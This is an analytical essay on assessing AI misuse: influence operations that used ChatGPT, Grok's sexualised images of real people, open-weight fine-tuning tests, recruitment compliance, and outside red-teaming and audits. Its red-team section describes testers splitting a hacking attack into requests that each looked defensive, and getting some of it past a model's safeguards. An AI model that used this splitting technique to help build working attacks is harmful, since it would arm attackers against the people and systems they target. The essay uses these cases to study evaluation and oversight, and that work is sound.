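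On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. In one, Russian operators apparently controlled a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader named Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one recording, an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to warn that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

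The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft the pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, the first campaigns it had reported that it considered high-impact (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). These are OpenAI's own ratings, but the public official denials support the view that the Russian campaign reached a real audience.

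### How new the misuse was

The methods in the October report were mostly old. Propagandists used front organisations and planted articles long before chatbots. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier. People in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced most of the think tank's original material.

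OpenAI's earlier reports describe a similar pattern. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased the campaigns' audiences. According to LAist, Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, said at the time that AI could produce content but did not help with the main challenge of getting it to people in a credible way. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that malicious users were adding AI to existing methods rather than building new ones around it.

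Nimmo's explanation also fits the campaigns of 2026. They reached more people because they had found ways to distribute their content, one through local staff and the other through willing editors. The increase in impact is therefore weak evidence that AI made the campaigns more effective. Nobody knows what the same operators would have achieved without ChatGPT, so the marginal risk is unknown.

Some tactics do change. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer whose content criticised the United States, a tactic the company thought was novel. The accounts also used ChatGPT to write code for automating logins and managing interactions on several platforms. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute,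 which calls itself an "expert community". A company that read about the institute and added research organisations used as fronts to its scenario list would have had that entry about six weeks before the October report.

Anthropic tests for this misuse before release by having a model run a simulated influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appears to have become too easy to show differences between models. The test measures how well a model can run a campaign by itself, whereas the Russian campaign that OpenAI observed depended on human staff and used AI for documents, scripts and office work.

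Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to ordinary practice. In its 16 scenarios, a simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose, often through routine tasks such as sorting posts or fixing code. Partial help counts as a failure. In one conversation, the model wrote legitimate campaign messages but declined to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

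### Grok and sexualised images of real people

Around the turn of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people on a large scale. This misuse was easy to foresee, since NIST's Generative AI Profile and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines had both listed such images as a risk by January 2025. xAI also had a warning from its own product in August 2025, when The Verge reported that Grok's video tool had produced topless footage of a famous singer for a reporter who had not asked for nudity.

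The design made the misuse unusually convenient because it put the photograph, the tool and an audience in one place. On X, the social network that belonged to xAI, a user could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the result appeared publicly in the same conversation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in revealing clothes as well as nudity.

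Testing for this scenario would have taken little effort. With an adult volunteer's consent, testers could have used a photograph and asked for the volunteer in a bikini, first directly and then in different words. If the tool had produced the image, it would not have been ready for a public network, whatever Grok's scores on weapons and hacking. A company could miss this problem if it focused on the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess, because they do not include such images. Signatories must, however, also look for other systemic risks.

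X tightened the safeguards only after the images had spread. On 9 January, it began letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok on the platform, which made misusers easier to identify but did not stop the images. On 14 January, it announced that it would block everyone, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to put real people in revealing clothing. X could have predicted the need for that restriction before the launch.

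Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the EU's law on online platforms, partly to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. The affair also led to the EU ban that took effect in December.

### Releasing a model that anyone can download

OpenAI expected that someone might use the open weights of gpt-oss, released in August 2025, to train the model further and make it more dangerous. To test for this misuse, its researchers did the same thing first, training one version to be as capable as they could make it in biology and another in hacking.

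Neither version reached the high-risk level in OpenAI's framework, and both did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had already released. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might increase biological capability slightly. OpenAI decided to publish the model.

The test suited the decision better than a test of refusals would have, because people can train refusals away. Its weakness is that the researchers had to guess how much money and skill future misusers would have. OpenAI also has no logs from people who run gpt-oss on their own computers. The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face show that people do remove safeguards, but not how they then use the models.

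### Companies that buy a model

A company that builds on someone else's model should check which version of the product a published safety figure describes. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to clearly harmful requests 99.53 percent of the time in its own chat product, but 94.67 percent of the time when customers connected to it directly, with no standing instructions. Answers that gave some harmful help were about eleven times as common over the direct connection, at 5.33 percent compared with 0.47 percent.

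Anthropic marks these answers strictly and ran both tests without its classifiers and monitoring, so neither figure is an estimate of real misuse. The difference between the two figures still matters to the company behind the example assistant because it writes its own standing instructions. It would be a mistake for the company to quote the 99.53 percent without rerunning the test on the finished assistant.

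Recruitment is a harder case because the law will require evidence. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) present guiding questions based on Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. They developed the questions with software developers and compliance staff at a bank, and address them mainly to the provider, the business that builds a recruitment tool on a bought model. An employer that builds such a tool for itself is also a provider.

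An employer that only uses the tool can still adapt the approach. Punzi and colleagues divide automated screening into five stages. The table adds an invented problem and check for each stage.

| Stage | What could go wrong | What a recruiter could do |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from a CV | The tool misses a qualification because the layout is unusual | Enter the same CV in three layouts and compare the results |
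| Turning the text into numbers that a computer can compare | The supplier changes the model, and similar applicants get different results | Ask for notice of changes and rerun 50 old applications |
| Scoring | A manager scores existing staff to decide whom to dismiss | Ask whether the supplier tested this, and block staff files |
| Making a shortlist | Recruiters read only the top ten | Mix in some low-ranked applications without their scores and see whether recruiters would choose them |
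| Final decision | A recruiter approves the list without reading it | Check how often recruiters open an application and disagree with the tool |

If these checks give poor results, the employer might reasonably use the tool for extracting facts but not for scoring, because extraction is easier to verify. Punzi and colleagues also point out that older methods, which compare weighted keywords, are relatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning. An employer may sometimes prefer one of these weaker methods because it can find the method's mistakes.

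The main obstacle is that the provider of the recruitment tool must show that it complies, but the model's developer holds some of the evidence. A closed model may be secret, and even an open one may be impossible to explain in detail. Punzi and colleagues warn that if the provider can't get the information, the employer may struggle to oversee the tool, and applicants ultimately bear the consequences. The recruiter can use the contract to demand test results and notice of changes, and should treat a refusal as a reason to choose another supplier.

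Punzi and colleagues have not yet shown that the toolkit prevents misuse. They illustrate it with a simplified example and leave empirical and quantitative evaluation to future work. An employer could start gathering evidence by recording which problems the questions revealed before the AI tool went into use and which appeared only afterwards.

### What outside testers add

Outside testers bring additional skills and a stronger incentive to find weaknesses. Anthropic hired several firms to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards against misuse for hacking. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers tried to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws and did not get a complete working attack from Fable alone.

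The testers reported 11 possible breaches in four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one consisted of finding and repairing a flaw, which its rules permit. In the other ten, the testers had divided the attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Six of those produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only when a second, less capable model helped complete the attack.

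Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable's help. If so, the breaches added little risk. Someone could test this by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone, with the same testers and time. Until someone does, the four attacks are evidence that dividing up a task can get useful help past the safeguards. Seventy-four hours is less than two working weeks for one person, and a criminal group could spend far longer.

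Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that had both harmful and legitimate uses. The attacker got useful answers to none of the harmful questions and two of the others. By the rule of three, the true success rate on similar harmful questions could still be about 3 percent.

Government testers can add knowledge that private firms lack, particularly about weapons and hostile states. They also find ordinary security flaws. In 2025, CAISI found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute has also tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards by attacking them, with help from the companies.

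All these testers depend on what a company chooses to give them. METR, a non-profit research group, assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Such automation is not misuse, but METR describes its access unusually clearly in a statement that Anthropic reproduces. METR could use the model for ten business days and see the model's reasoning, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

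METR still reached some of its own conclusions. It suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model increased their productivity, and thought that training might have prepared the new model for tasks similar to one of METR's tests. A company's own employees may be slower to raise such doubts about their work.

Outside testers seldom see how real users behave, and that information matters as much as access to the model. A tester with a new account can discover that a trick works but not how many people already use it. The tester also cannot check whether staff act on warnings from the monitoring system unless the company shares its records.

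*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits to fill this gap. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims, and would examine staff decisions and security as well as models. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the second, they see more and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

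An audit can also go out of date within days if the model, its filters or its users change. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when they no longer apply. For the example assistant, a finding that the bank fraud safeguards work might expire when the company changes its model or raises the limit on messages.

### Watching what happens after release

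A company can use monitoring to correct its forecast only if it records enough to investigate. For each suspicious event, the company behind the example assistant should log the account, the time, the version of the model and its instructions, the tools involved, the reason for the alarm and what staff decided. It also needs to keep the conversation, at least for a while.

It is difficult to decide how long to keep conversations. Antoniuk reports that the earliest article from the Iranian campaign appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026. A log of only the last 30 days would show a small part of a campaign like that, but keeping every conversation for 15 months would expose a great deal of private information to theft or misuse by staff. The company could delete most conversations after 30 days and keep for longer those that a person has confirmed as suspicious.

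Investigators should look beyond the harmful text. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses, which revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. According to Johnson, the operatives also discussed wages and hiring in these reports, which led OpenAI to conclude that they probably controlled the think tank. A filter that looked only for propaganda would have missed the discussion of wages and hiring.

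The campaign also shows how an incident can add scenarios to the list. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operators hid their location with VPNs, so a company that relies on blocking a country should also test for access through VPNs. In another scenario, an employee of the think tank might honestly ask the example assistant to summarise local news, without knowing that the request served a foreign campaign. Screening that request would achieve nothing, so the company would have to look for links between accounts or act on a tip from outside.

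A company should revisit its list of foreseeable misuses whenever a case involves an actor, tool or step that no entry covers, or a listed misuse does much more harm than expected. For example, influence campaigns had been on OpenAI's list for years, but a campaign rated 5, when 1 or 2 is normal, is a reason to reconsider how much harm such campaigns are likely to do.

### Comparing the forecast with events

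Suppose the company behind the example assistant forecast how many accounts would attempt three kinds of misuse in the assistant's first three months. All the numbers are invented.

| Misuse | Forecast | Accounts found | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in a bank's name | 20 to 60 | 55 | Estimate how many it missed before deciding that the forecast was right |
| Photographs of fake damage | 100 to 300 | 4 | Ask shops what they have seen before lowering the forecast |
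| Fake restaurant reviews | Not on the list | 30 | Write a new scenario and ask why nobody thought of it |

The company's figure of 55 accounts for bank fraud is within the forecast, but it includes only the accounts the company knows about. Suppose its own monitoring found 40 of them and banks reported 25, with 10 accounts in both groups. Monitoring therefore caught 10 of the 25 accounts that banks reported, or 40 percent. If it also caught 40 percent of all fraudulent accounts, the total would be 100, well above the forecast.

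Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. They mark some, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks. The method assumes the two searches are independent. Here they probably aren't, because both the company and the banks are more likely to notice a fraudster who sends thousands of messages. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate of 100 too low.

The fake damage figure, by contrast, may be too low. The company could have found only four accounts because the misuse is rare, or because shops don't know where the pictures came from and have no way to report them. It can test its detection by having staff make some fake damage pictures from ordinary accounts. If monitoring misses most of them, the low count is weak evidence that the misuse is rare.

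Ranges let the company check its judgement across many scenarios. If it is 90 percent confident in each range, about nine in ten should contain the eventual figure. If only half do, its forecasters are overconfident and should use wider ranges next time. The company should make this comparison before anyone edits the original forecast.

If detected misuse falls after a new safeguard is introduced, the safeguard may have stopped the people misusing the model, or they may have moved to another model or learned to avoid detection. Other companies and banks may be able to tell which, because a fraud that has only moved will keep producing victims.

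### Whether companies should mark their own tests

The most common criticism of this work is that the same company chooses the tests, runs them, interprets the results and profits from the release. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. Public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Even when outsiders get confidential access, the developer can substantially influence when they test, what they examine and what they publish.

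Anthropic's influence test shows how the problem can arise without dishonesty. A high score might have led to stronger measures, but Anthropic decided that the test was no longer good enough to settle the question. That may well be correct, but if the score had been low, the company would have had little reason to question the test, and the result might have reassured readers. Doubts about a test are more credible if the company publishes them before it sees the score.

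Developers reply partly through what they publish. Anthropic reports unfavourable results, including the crossed virology levels, the four attacks that succeeded with a second model's help and a lower harmless response rate than its previous models had. It also raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low after incidents in hacking tests. The company uses outside evidence in its release decisions and says that it redacts some details. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, since a full account of a safeguard could help people defeat it.

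This is a fair defence against the charge that companies hide bad news, but it does not answer the objection that they decide how to interpret it. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaches, and readers learn of them from Anthropic's explanation of why they were not serious. Trajectory Labs may agree with that explanation, but readers would have better evidence if it had published its own account.

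Moving the decisions to auditors would create problems of its own. An auditor paid by the developer may want to be hired again, and few people with the necessary skills have never worked for a developer. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and working for a developer. They also want researchers to look for other ways of paying for audits. Several of them work for organisations that test AI systems and so may gain from a market for audits, although that does not make the proposal wrong.

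Developers could fix part of the problem without waiting for an auditing industry. Before testing begins, a developer can give an outside group its pass mark and its valid reasons for discarding a result. The group can then publish its own verdict beside the developer's, with only dangerous details removed. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but everyone could see whether it had followed its own rules.
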